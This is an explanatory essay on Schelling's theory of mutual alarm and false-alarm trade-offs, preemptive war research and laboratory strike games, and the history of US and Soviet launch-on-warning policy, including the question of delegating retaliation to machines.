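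The same invention would help two rivals whose chance of attacking for other reasons was 3 per cent. They would already be using the sensitive setting, so their risk of a mistaken attack would fall from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Whether a better detector makes war less likely can therefore depend on how frightened its buyers already were, and can't be determined by testing only the detector's accuracy.

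Schelling wrote that the perverse innovations were those that "raise the marginal cost of R", meaning that each further gain in recognition brings a larger increase in false alarms, but the example works by lowering that marginal cost. If it rose, a side that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would settle for a lower R, and so for fewer false alarms. Its rival might respond differently, because a side that recognises fewer attacks is easier to surprise, which makes a mistaken attack on it less damaging to the attacker. Schelling may have had that in mind, or he may have made a slip. The paper did contain a small typo in one of its equations, which Wilson corrected.

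Another way to reduce both errors is to combine several judgments. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, modelled a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate. Suppose the coalition has four members, and each votes to retaliate 90 per cent of the time if an attack is real and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Aambø's formula gives these results.

| Votes needed to retaliate | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates by mistake |
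|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 65.6% | 0.01% |

Requiring three votes is better on both counts than trusting any one member. In Aambø's simulations of such coalitions, giving every member an equal vote did best and leaving the decision to one member did worst. A majority was usually the best threshold, but Aambø's measure weights the two error rates equally, which few people would accept for nuclear weapons.

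The simulations also assume that members make mistakes independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely in practice. Four machine detectors trained on the same data may all mistake the same flock of birds for bombers, in which case their four votes provide little more evidence than one.

### How much an alarm proves

To judge how likely it is that a particular alarm is real, a commander needs to know R, B and how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Statisticians call this last probability the *base rate* or *prior*.

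Suppose a detector detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in every 100,000 checks when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack at any check is one in a million, 100 million checks will include about 100 attacks. The system will detect about 99 of them but also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm |
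|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Even the first row assumes too high a rate of attack. If the detector makes one check a minute, a one-in-a-million chance of attack at each check means an attack about every two years. If attacks came once a century, only about one alarm in 500 would be real, and there would still be a false alarm about every ten weeks.

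The same problem affects any search for something rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes it in systems that screen large populations for terrorists or fraudsters, and notes a parallel in cybersecurity, where most alarms are false even when intrusion detectors are highly accurate. A false alarm is more dangerous in a system that warns of surprise attack, because a government that retaliates against it starts a war, whereas a security analyst can ignore most alarms and still do the job.

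Fear can also spread through the base rate. When a rival loosens its criterion, an attack becomes more likely, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. A commander who doubted it last month may reasonably believe it during a crisis. But he may also have overestimated the danger. If he thinks the chance of attack is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million, he will be 99 per cent sure of an alarm that has a 9 per cent chance of being real.

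Nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear attack, and most of the evidence about it comes from politics, intelligence and the other government's statements rather than from radar. A machine with authority to retaliate would still need a figure for it, at least implicitly, because any threshold for acting depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Someone would also have to decide how that figure should change in a crisis. A detector's reported confidence may not help much. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, the detectors' confidence was less well calibrated than that of the labels they were trained on.

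A person who checks the alarm can use this outside evidence only if he is willing to conclude that the machine is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to *automation bias*, which is trusting a machine too readily. It recommends training in decision-making and in AI, but warns that reducing excessive trust does not automatically prevent excessive distrust. It leaves mid- and late-career officers, who are closer to the people who would judge a nuclear alarm, to future research.

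### The multiplier from Keynesian economics

Wilson's claim that Schelling borrowed from Keynesian economics is based on the structure of this second model. In Keynesian models of national income, one person's spending is another person's income. An extra dollar of investment raises incomes, which raises spending, which raises incomes again by a smaller amount. If people spend a share *k* of each extra dollar, the total increase in income is 1/(1 − *k*) dollars, which economists call the multiplier.

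A small rise in one side's B spreads in the same way. The multiplier is 1/(1 − the product of the two reaction slopes), or about 5.3 when both slopes are 0.9. If a technical fault adds 0.001 to one side's B, that side's B eventually rises by a total of 0.0053 and its rival's by 0.0047.

As evidence, Wilson points to Schelling's test for stability, which was whether one curve crosses another from below. Schelling had applied the same test to a model of economic growth in 1947. In 1948 he published a new version of the national income graph, which the economist Paul Samuelson named the "Schelling diagram". He had also called an economic system without a finite multiplier "explosive" in 1946, and he used the same word to describe mutual alarm in 1958.

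Schelling never saw the connection, even when Wilson asked him about his early work. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his ideas, quotes a 2013 foreword in which Schelling recalled learning about the stability of deterrence in the late 1950s and acknowledged the influence of Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. But Wohlstetter's essay came several months after Schelling's paper. Wilson found that the word "stability" first appeared in Wohlstetter's speaking notes in May 1958, just after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND.

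The model's origin in economics matters for how far to trust it. Keynesians had a reason to assume stability and reject models without it, because the economy had kept going at a fairly steady level. Schelling had no such record for nuclear deterrence in 1958. He also gave no estimate of either side's reaction slope, and without one nobody can use his condition to judge whether a real rivalry is stable. Wilson points out that even the economists' models, which had a long record behind them, failed badly in the 1970s, when high inflation and stagnant employment arrived together.

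Wilson also questions the assumption that each side treats its rival's setting as fixed. The assumption resembles one in an old model of two competing producers, which Schelling's teacher William Fellner had called incoherent because each producer keeps expecting the other not to change and keeps being wrong. This objection weakens the account of gradual adjustment much more than it weakens the prisoner's dilemma, since Schelling showed that two sides who know each other's equipment but cannot see each other's settings have an equilibrium at the same point. In the two-setting example, each side prefers the sensitive alarm whatever its rival chooses.

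### A model with no clock

Schelling admitted in a footnote that he was ignoring time. False alarms accumulate over the years, so B should be a chance per month or per year. The system can fail to recognise an attack only when there is one, so 1 − R is a chance per attack. He avoided the difficulty by assuming a fixed period, but the comparison depends heavily on how long that period is. A 0.1 per cent chance of a mistaken attack each month comes to about 30 per cent over thirty years, and there may never be a real attack for the system to recognise.

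The model also leaves out any checking after an alarm, such as calling another radar station or waiting for a second sweep. A false alarm leads straight to an attack. The model can therefore represent the difference between a government with thirty minutes to check and one with five only by giving the first a better R for the same B.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) reintroduces time by modelling an intelligence analyst who receives evidence bit by bit and must decide when to alert the leaders. An early alert is more likely to be false, but a late one may leave too little time for the leaders' plans. The worked example is the period just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In a model like this, how much evidence the analyst can wait for depends on how long the response takes. Leaders whose plans need an hour's notice must accept a weaker warning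 than leaders whose forces can respond in ten minutes or survive without responding at all. A machine that analyses the data faster would leave more time for checking, but that time is lost if the machine also has authority to act at once.

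## The premium on haste, and whether fear of being struck first starts wars

Schelling brought time back into the argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter on what he called the dynamics of mutual alarm. The chapter, which has no equations, is about the *premium on haste*, his phrase for the advantage of acting first, or of answering quickly, if war comes. He thought no other feature of military forces did more to turn peace into all-out war, because he found it hard to see how a false alarm or a moment of panic could start such a war without that premium. A government that gains nothing by striking an hour before its enemy and loses nothing by striking an hour after can wait for better evidence.

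Schelling had already made this case in his 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, which started from novels about accidental nuclear war. He distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock might well cause more accidents, but it could also make war less likely, because a government with some of its bombers safely airborne has less need to act on an ambiguous alarm.

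### Armies that had to arrive first

Schelling's main example was the summer of 1914. Railways could carry an army to the frontier in a few days, and reserve systems let a country call up several times as many men as it could afford to keep in uniform. Staff officers had timetabled the trains, horses, hay and ammunition so tightly that nobody could pause the process without wrecking it. In Schelling's view, a partial mobilisation was worse than a late one. Because a country prepared to meet an attack in much the same way as it prepared to launch one, its neighbours could not tell which it intended.

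The Russian Tsar wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary before it could defeat Serbia and turn its forces against Russia. His army's plan for this used the railways differently from its plan for war with Germany, and the generals could not switch plans halfway through. Mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would leave Russia exposed to a German attack, but if he mobilised against both, Germany would see Russia preparing for war and might mobilise in return.

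Schelling thought that war rewards haste only in some circumstances. He imagined the same countries as islands, each with a hundred miles of rough water between it and its worst enemy. An invader would need days to load its ships, and the defender could sink them on the way or fight on the beaches. A government unsure of its neighbour's intentions could wait, because being a few days late would hardly matter. Its defensive preparations would not threaten anybody.

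Ministers in this example had days to read telegrams, hold meetings and change their minds. They still felt hurried because they feared the other army would reach the frontier first, so a faster decision-maker would only have started the trains sooner.

Schelling expected a similar race in a world without nuclear weapons. Countries would still know how to build them, and in a crisis the first to produce a few dozen megatons could hope to dominate its rival. That race might last weeks or months, so people would have plenty of time to think despite a strong premium on haste throughout.

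### Readiness that runs out

Fail-safe gave leaders a few hours between sending the bombers up and committing them to an attack. Schelling pointed out that the bombers had to fly towards their targets at once, since circling near home would waste fuel they might need. If leaders then called them back, the bombers would land with tired crews and empty tanks, some needing repairs, and no longer synchronized. For a while the force would be easier to destroy, and less able to attack, than if it had never left the ground.

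Leaders who knew this might feel pressed to attack while the bombers were still well placed. Or they might keep the bombers on the runway when they should launch them, for fear that a false alarm would leave the force less ready. Schelling believed that the Strategic Air Command understood the problem and had taken precautions, but these cost money and depended on how engineers had designed the aircraft and runways years before.

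Schelling found the same premium on haste elsewhere. Early missiles could not hold their fuel for long, so whoever fuelled one had a reason to hurry. Bomb shelters could also create this pressure, because a government that sent its people underground before a war might find after two or three weeks that they could not bear to stay there any longer. He thought one of the best reasons to stock shelters well was so that a government would not have to go to war quickly.

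He called this the dynamic side of stability, meaning how each side's reasons for attacking change as both prepare for war. Preparing can weaken those reasons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States spread its bombers over extra airfields, including some at large cities. This made the bombers harder to destroy and, if anything, slightly less ready for a coordinated surprise attack. If both sides prepare in this way, each may have less to gain from attacking than it had before.

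If both sides are on high alert, the first to stand down is exposed to attack by the other. In his 1960 essay, Schelling proposed preparing for what he called synchronised relaxation, with a timetable both sides could accept and observers each could invite at short notice.

A leader can fire the weapons at the far end of this scale by flipping a switch, and they arrive almost without warning and do decisive damage. They need no trains and burn no fuel while their owners wait. With such weapons, Schelling wrote, the outcome of a crisis depends simply on "who first finds the suspense unbearable." If leaders on one side think the other side's leaders are close to that point, they have more reason to flip the switch themselves.

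Quick reactions would not save the victim here, because there is almost no warning. A machine could help its owner only by striking first, and someone would have to decide beforehand what evidence should trigger it. The owner would do better with weapons that can survive an attack.

### Reacting in time or surviving

Schelling saw two ways to convince an enemy that a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation. A government can buy radar, satellites and alarms that give it the minutes it needs to launch its weapons before the enemy destroys them. Or it can buy weapons that can survive the attack, such as missiles in hardened silos or on submarines.

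Either can deter an attack, so they are partly substitutes, and they compete for the same money. But they require different things of a government when an alarm sounds. A government that depends on reacting within fifteen minutes has to choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of its ability to retaliate. Good sensors do not solve this problem, because, as Schelling put it, the person in charge may be "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer."

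Schelling took that sentence as a reason to buy submarines, though someone making the speed argument could take it as a case for installing the computer. A government whose weapons can survive an attack has time to find out what set off the alarm. Its enemy knows this, so he has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too. Schelling called this double security. Missiles that can leave their silos minutes after a warning can also leave without one, so a faster reaction does not reassure the enemy in the same way.

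The vulnerability of weapons can be more important than their number. In Schelling's example, if one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield, catching the enemy's aircraft on the ground matters more than having the larger air force. The 2,000 vulnerable bombers in his earlier comparison would also give the enemy more to fear than the 200 safe ones, because they could do far more damage in a first strike, even though they could retaliate no better.

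In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling concluded from this reasoning that weapons able to destroy cities but not missiles could be the more stabilising kind, because they deter an attack without tempting either side to strike first. He compared the result to an exchange of hostages. He also doubted that fewer weapons always meant fewer accidents. Safety locks, double checks and cautious rules will stop some weapons from firing in time, so a government with very few weapons will face more pressure to do without these safeguards than one with plenty to spare.

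A government can also reduce the pressure by preparing smaller responses. Schelling quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who had studied the failure of warning before Pearl Harbor. She observed that the United States could act on ambiguous evidence in the Cuban crisis because it could act in small steps. If its only options had been drastic, it would have hesitated longer.

### The canoe and the rowboat

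Schelling also made a case against too much stability. A canoe can be safer than a rowboat, he wrote, if it makes the passengers more careful, especially if they are inclined to squabble. Governments may likewise avoid small wars if they believe one could grow into a nuclear war that nobody intended. He still thought the world was much more likely to have too little stability than too much.

Yet Schelling had also advised governments to use the danger. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo he wrote in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin. He argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should choose targets for their effect on Soviet leaders' sense of risk and treat the damage as incidental. President Kennedy read the memo, and his national security adviser noted that it had made a deep impression.

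The defence official Paul Nitze later objected to the idea. If one side used three weapons, he argued, the other might use six and the first would answer with twelve, until one side decided to stop sending messages and take the advantage of a full first strike. His objection is strongest where there is a premium on haste, because each exchange then gives both sides more reason to go straight to a full strike.

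The canoe analogy also assumes that the passengers are afraid of drowning. A machine that retaliates by a fixed rule feels no fear, so any extra caution would have to come from the people who decide whether to switch it on, or whether to provoke a country that has.

### Schelling's four conditions

Schelling's account rests on four conditions: striking first brings an advantage, neither side can rule out an attack, warning is fallible, and waiting for certainty may destroy the ability to respond. Delegation to a machine is not one of them, and all four can hold when people make every decision, as they did in his examples. Handing the decision to a machine does not reduce the advantage of striking first or make a rival's intentions clearer, and it may make warning more or less reliable. It does help with the fourth condition, but only by speeding up the response.

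### How often fear of attack has started a war

Schelling explained how fear of being struck first could cause a war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 to see how often it had. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon, which excluded wars of greed and preventive wars. He found three, or about 4 per cent, and in all three the attacker had other motives as well.

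| War | What the attacker feared | Another motive |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914 | Germany feared the mobilising Russian army | Some German leaders expected Russia to be stronger within a few years |
| China's entry into the Korean War, 1950 | China feared that American forces advancing through North Korea would threaten it next | It wanted to save an allied government |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Israel feared the Egyptian army massing in Sinai | Egypt had closed a strait that Israel had said it would fight to keep open |

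The 1967 war fits Schelling's account best. A year earlier, *Arms and Influence* had used Israel as an example of the premium on haste in a war without nuclear weapons. Israel's army consisted largely of reservists, whom the economy could not spare for long. If its neighbours prepared to attack, Israel would have to decide whether to call up the reservists and then whether to strike while it could. In May 1967 it called them up, and on 5 June its air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground.

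Israel had struck first in 1967, but it chose not to in 1973. On the morning of 6 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir was warned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. She approved a large call-up but refused her chief of staff's request to strike first, partly because she wanted to be sure of American support. Reiter thought that political drawbacks of this kind help explain why preemptive wars are so rare. Israel had also held Sinai since 1967, so an attack across the Suez Canal would begin much further from its cities, which made waiting less dangerous, though still very damaging.

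*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher count than Reiter's three. Its best estimate is that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. It estimates the share at 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. These figures combine the two motives, so they need not conflict with Reiter's count if most of the 23 wars were preventive.

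A stronger reply is that an advantage in striking first can help cause wars that are not preemptive. Fearon treated war as a failure to agree on a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute territory worth 100, that a war would cost each 15, and that each has an even chance of winning. Each would accept 35 or more rather than fight, so both would accept any division that gives each side between 35 and 65. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each needs at least 45, and the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. At 70 per cent, each needs at least 55, and no division will satisfy both.

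The advantage of striking first causes war by itself only in the last case. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes that the advantage is rarely large enough to outweigh the costs of war, which agrees with Reiter's finding. It adds that a smaller advantage still narrows the range and so can contribute to other kinds of war. Stephen Van Evera suggested another indirect effect in *Causes of War* (1999). Governments that hope to move first, or fear that others will, hide their plans and grievances, which makes the dispute harder to settle by talking.

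Reiter's figure also does not measure how dangerous a premium on haste is when one exists. Measuring that would require counting the crises in which leaders thought they faced such a premium, including those that ended peacefully. If three of only six such crises had led to war, the danger would be very great, even though those three made up fewer than one in twenty of all wars. If there had been three hundred such crises, the danger would be far smaller.

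There have been too few nuclear crises to show whether fear of being struck first starts wars. No government has launched a preemptive nuclear attack. But suppose there have been ten crises in which one might have, each with a risk as high as 26 per cent. The chance of getting through all ten without such an attack would still have been about one in twenty.

### Did the timetables start the First World War?

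With so few cases, 1914 matters a lot, and historians disagree about it. A. J. P. Taylor made the railway explanation famous in *War by Time-Table* (1969). Ham, in *War by train timetable*, describes a version in which governments could not stop the "runaway trains", and adds that the generals had more say over the trains than the war offices nominally in charge of them.

Herwig, in *The Marne, 1914*, denies that any war plan caused the First World War. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues more broadly that Schelling and others based their views of surprise attack and arms races on a simplistic reading of history.

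Events in St Petersburg give some support to each side. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II approved mobilisation against both Germany and Austria-Hungary. That evening he received a telegram from the German emperor, cancelled the order and settled for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals and foreign minister raised the objection found in Schelling's account, that mobilising only in part would wreck the plan for facing Germany, and the next day he gave way. But he had been able to stop the general mobilisation before it began, and he had a day to think before he ordered it again.

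The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991) that leaders in 1914 broadly understood that general mobilisation would lead to war. On this view, they took the risk knowingly, and military plans did not force them into war against their will. Germany was in the greatest hurry because its planners had chosen to have troops seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising. German leaders who wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming had a preventive motive, which slower mobilisation would not have removed.

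The railways were probably one of several causes of the war in 1914. The case that they left leaders no choice is much weaker, so 1914 is a poor precedent for the claim that fast machinery takes decisions away from people.

### Strike games in the laboratory

It is hard to show that any leader attacked from fear alone, because most attackers also stand to gain something. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a laboratory game that removes this gain. Two players each have some money and a button. Pressing the button costs a player a little, costs the other player much more, and stops the other player from pressing theirs. If neither presses before time runs out, both keep all their money. The game is close to Schelling's weapons launched by a switch, except that an attacker always ends up with less money than if neither player had pressed.

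A significant proportion of the players attacked anyway. The experimenters had sorted people into groups that meant nothing outside the game, and the attack rate did not depend on whether the opponent belonged to the same group. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, interprets the attackers as paying to protect their remaining money, even when they have no good reason to expect an attack.

A little suspicion is enough to make striking first worthwhile. If pressing the button costs 100 yen and being struck costs 1,000, a player does better by striking at once whenever he puts the chance of an attack above one in ten. The result bears on an assumption central to Schelling's first game, that two sides will both hold back if they can both see that peace is best for them. In the strike game, peace is plainly best for both players, yet many people do not trust a stranger to hold back.

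Some players might attack because they enjoy hurting others. Giving the button to only one player is a way to check, since that player has nothing to fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested both motives in a follow-up with 176 participants and confirmed the earlier finding that people attack out of fear, not spite.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, reached a similar result with a longer game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all earnings so far, can earn much less from then on and can never strike back. By comparing four versions of the game, they separated spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could considerably reduce the hostility. This fear resembles that of the peaceful leaders in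 Baliga and Sjöström's model, who fear a small number of hawks.

In *Preemptive Strikes* (2017), the psychologist Nir Halevy reported five studies, two of which varied the risk of attack in a strike game played for money. Players struck first more often when the risk was higher, as Schelling would have expected. What they believed about the danger seems to have mattered more than how frightened they felt. People who had just recalled a hopeful experience attacked less than others, but recalling a frightening one did not make people attack more.

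Governments decide as groups, and the evidence on groups is less consistent. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, set individuals and groups of three against each other, because earlier research had found that belonging to a group makes people greedier. If so, a cabinet may have motives for attacking that the two-person game leaves out. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, in *What Makes People Go to War?*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that defensive intentions motivate groups to strike first and to retaliate. But in the first of three experiments in Song (2023), *Preemptive Strikes or not*, people facing a possible attack from another group felt intense fear and hope, and struck first no more or less than before.

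*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) describes a different experiment, on prevention. One player grows stronger between two rounds of bargaining, and the declining player can accept the rising player's offer or fight. Fights were rarer when the shift in power was smaller, when the players could talk or met repeatedly, and, most notably, when the rising player could make a binding commitment to a future offer. None of these conditions involves reaction time.

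These experiments show that fear can be enough to make people attack when neither greed nor spite gives them a reason, but they cannot show how often a government would do the same. The players are mostly students who risk a small sum against a stranger. They have no advisers and don't face the political consequences, such as losing allies or answering to voters, that Reiter thought restrained real leaders. Kashihara and Shimizu adapted the strike game for a preregistered study of how 1,153 people in Japan respond to a perceived threat of attack by immigrants, but a larger sample of individuals still cannot show how a cabinet with an army would act.

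The two main games also do not test Schelling's remedy. In both, a player who is struck cannot strike back, so every player's weapons are as vulnerable as bombers on an open runway. An experimenter could let some players strike back after an attack and see whether their opponents, who would no longer gain safety by striking first, became more willing to wait.

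## Launch on warning: who decides in the minutes available

Schelling wanted governments to build weapons that could survive an attack, so that they would have time to decide how to respond. A government that plans to launch on warning accepts having little time and tries to decide before the enemy's warheads land.

### Half an hour, step by step

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the American silos. The published figures for each step of the American response come from different decades, but together they give a rough timetable.

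| Minutes after the enemy's launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Enemy missiles leave their silos |
| 1 to 4 | Satellites see the heat of the engines, and the alert reaches a command centre |
| 15 | Ground radars pick up the warheads and confirm the attack |
| 15 to 23 | Officers assess the data and brief the president, who decides |
| 23 to 30 | The order goes out, crews check it and launch, and the missiles climb out of danger |
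| 30 | Enemy warheads land |

The satellite times are for China's system and come from the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). Most of the other times come from declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. American radars in the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning. A 1975 RAND report estimated that the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

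That leaves about eight minutes after radar confirmation for assessment, briefing and decision. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, puts the president's share at three to seven minutes. A president willing to act on satellite warning alone would have up to 19 minutes, so waiting for a second kind of sensor uses more than half the time.

Launch procedures also limit how long a president has to decide. In the early 1970s, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas counted 15 minutes between the decision and the launch, so the president would have had to decide at the moment the radars confirmed the attack. The launch crews' part took 11 of those minutes, up from six, because the Air Force wanted to be sure that no crew would launch before every crew was ready. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer at the time, later told the National Security Archive that the crews needed three minutes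 at most.

Missiles fired from submarines can arrive much sooner. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) gives the flight time of strategic missiles as 15 to 30 minutes. If the flight takes 15 minutes and the launch still takes seven, the president would have to decide by the eighth minute, four to seven minutes after the first alert.

A 1981 American study examined an even faster attack, in which the first strikes on command posts and communications came only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the sea. It found that no combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, get a decision and send out the orders in that time. Even a president who decided instantly would have needed officers to assess the warning first and working communications afterwards. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve the communications.

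### How the option entered the American war plan

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising President Eisenhower, told him that infrared sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before the enemy destroyed them. A year later the planning board of the National Security Council questioned whether the United States should fire missiles, which nobody could call back, on the evidence of a warning system alone. It asked for sensors that would detect actual nuclear explosions.

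Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, told a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch. But according to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In 1962 he rejected the general's plan for warning satellites, partly because stronger silos had made early warning less important.

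The United States gained the means to launch quickly during the Cuban missile crisis, when the first Minuteman missiles entered their silos. The Air Force secretary told Kennedy that, once on normal alert, all twenty missiles in the first group could launch within thirty seconds. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to keep the missiles from taking off. They thought launching on warning was the best military answer. They knew it was politically unacceptable but expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved.

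In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial alarms from one type of radar were false, but that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Such satellites entered service in the early 1970s. On 1 October 1979 the war plan gained an option to launch on warning, using only Minuteman missiles. Officials called it "launch under attack", but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined that as a launch after a warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning.

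William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, objected that autumn in a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also complained that the planned strike would hit already empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, and could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the American warheads arriving in the second.

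Odom wanted Brzezinski to have the option removed, but the memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. Within weeks, the satellites helped expose a false alarm. They were evidently good enough to show that no missiles were coming, though that is much easier than providing enough evidence to justify a launch.

In 1981 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), his policy for nuclear war. The United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would "leave Soviet planners with strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". It would also be ready to launch its bombers, which it could recall, on warning that an attack had begun. According to the National Security Archive, the directive apparently forbade launching missiles on warning but left the "launch under attack" option in the war plan. It is hard to say what this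 ruled out, because the Joint Chiefs had given the two terms the same meaning.

### An option the enemy cannot rule out

The United States was deliberately ambiguous about whether it would launch on warning. In 1970 Harold Brown argued for having the ability to do so without adopting it as doctrine. Later, as Carter's defence secretary, he put launch under attack into the war plan. The 1975 RAND report advised the government to develop the ability as a deterrent, but not to announce it or let retaliation depend on it. At a White House meeting that year, the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft thought it was not a disadvantage if the United States appeared irrational to the Soviets on this point.

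Suppose a Soviet attack could destroy 900 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. If Soviet planners thought there was a one-in-three chance that they would hit empty silos and receive all 1,000 missiles in return, that risk might well deter them, even if no president would ever have ordered a launch on warning.

But keeping the option open requires ready missiles and practised crews, which make it easier to use. Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and said the whole force and its command system worked to that timing. A president with five minutes to choose would probably lean towards what the organisation had rehearsed. The other side can also see these preparations and may conclude that it has to be equally quick.

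Handing the launch decision to a machine with a fixed rule would turn the option of launching on warning into a commitment. The government could still keep the rule secret and leave its enemy uncertain, but it could no longer decide not to launch, a choice central to NSDD-13.

### What the hurry was for

Defenders of launch on warning mainly cited the vulnerability of the silos. As Soviet missiles became more accurate, they said, the United States could either replace its land-based missiles at great expense or make sure they were launched before the warheads arrived. Frank Perez, an intelligence official at the State Department, added that a president who could launch on warning would have an alternative to absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever was left.

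Critics feared that launch on warning could start a war by mistake. Paul Nitze, usually a hard-liner on the Soviet Union, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he thought vulnerable silos might force the country into it. He saw two alternatives, building a first-strike force or moving all the missiles to sea. A 1978 Pentagon study found that the option might strengthen deterrence but concluded that the country should not rely on it to keep the missile force effective. The president and his possible successors would all have to know the warning systems thoroughly, and authority would have to pass to a successor at once if communications with the president failed. According to the study, a president could decide in the minutes available, but no policy should force him to.

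The United States already had submarines that could survive an attack and destroy Soviet cities, so some officials argued that vulnerable silos were not a serious problem. Losing the silos mattered more to war planners, who wanted to hit "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, before the Soviet Union could use the weapons there. In the 1960s the Air Force assigned about 600 of these targets to the Minutemen. Part of the time pressure therefore came from the planners' choice of targets, since a government that only wants to be sure of retaliating can wait much longer. If Odom was right about the empty silos, the 1979 option would have rushed the president without achieving the planners' purpose.

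A country that rides out an attack loses most of its land-based missiles, and perhaps its leaders and communications, before it retaliates. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials have nevertheless usually said publicly that they prefer this option because it gives them more time to understand what has happened. In 2015, Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, urged the American and Russian presidents to abandon launch on warning.

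Putting fewer missiles on alert may not help. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) concluded that cutting each side's high-alert force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the risk, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike as before.

### Waiting for the first explosion

In the late 1960s, Soviet missile designers disagreed so fiercely about strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending ride-out, which would delay the decision to launch until after an attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough to give leaders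 time to decide.

The Soviet Union also set a lower standard for retaliation. According to one document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Because it considered that sufficient, it had little reason to fear losing the rest.

Soviet procedure divided the decision into stages.

1. The warning system raises an alarm and classes it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
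2. Officers check it and set up a conference call, probably between the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a *preliminary command*, which makes it physically possible for a launch order to reach the missiles.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

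The third step, like sending up bombers under fail-safe, committed nobody to war. The leaders could still choose to do nothing at the fifth step, and Podvig thinks they might have treated a single nuclear explosion as an accident and not retaliated.

From the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to complete the fifth step while the attack was still going on. This is a compromise between launch on warning and ride-out. It saves some of the missiles and removes the danger of answering an attack that never happened. But it required a huge programme to strengthen the missiles and their silos, so that one could take off even after warheads had hit the silo next door. It also left time for the enemy to kill the leaders. The preliminary command therefore authorised a reserve command post to order the launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General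 Staff. (Some Soviet officials wanted to make this automatic.)

The Soviet government never tried to explain any of this to the Americans. Schelling's padlocks keep the peace only if the other side can see them, and American planners kept preparing for an enemy that might strike first or launch within minutes.

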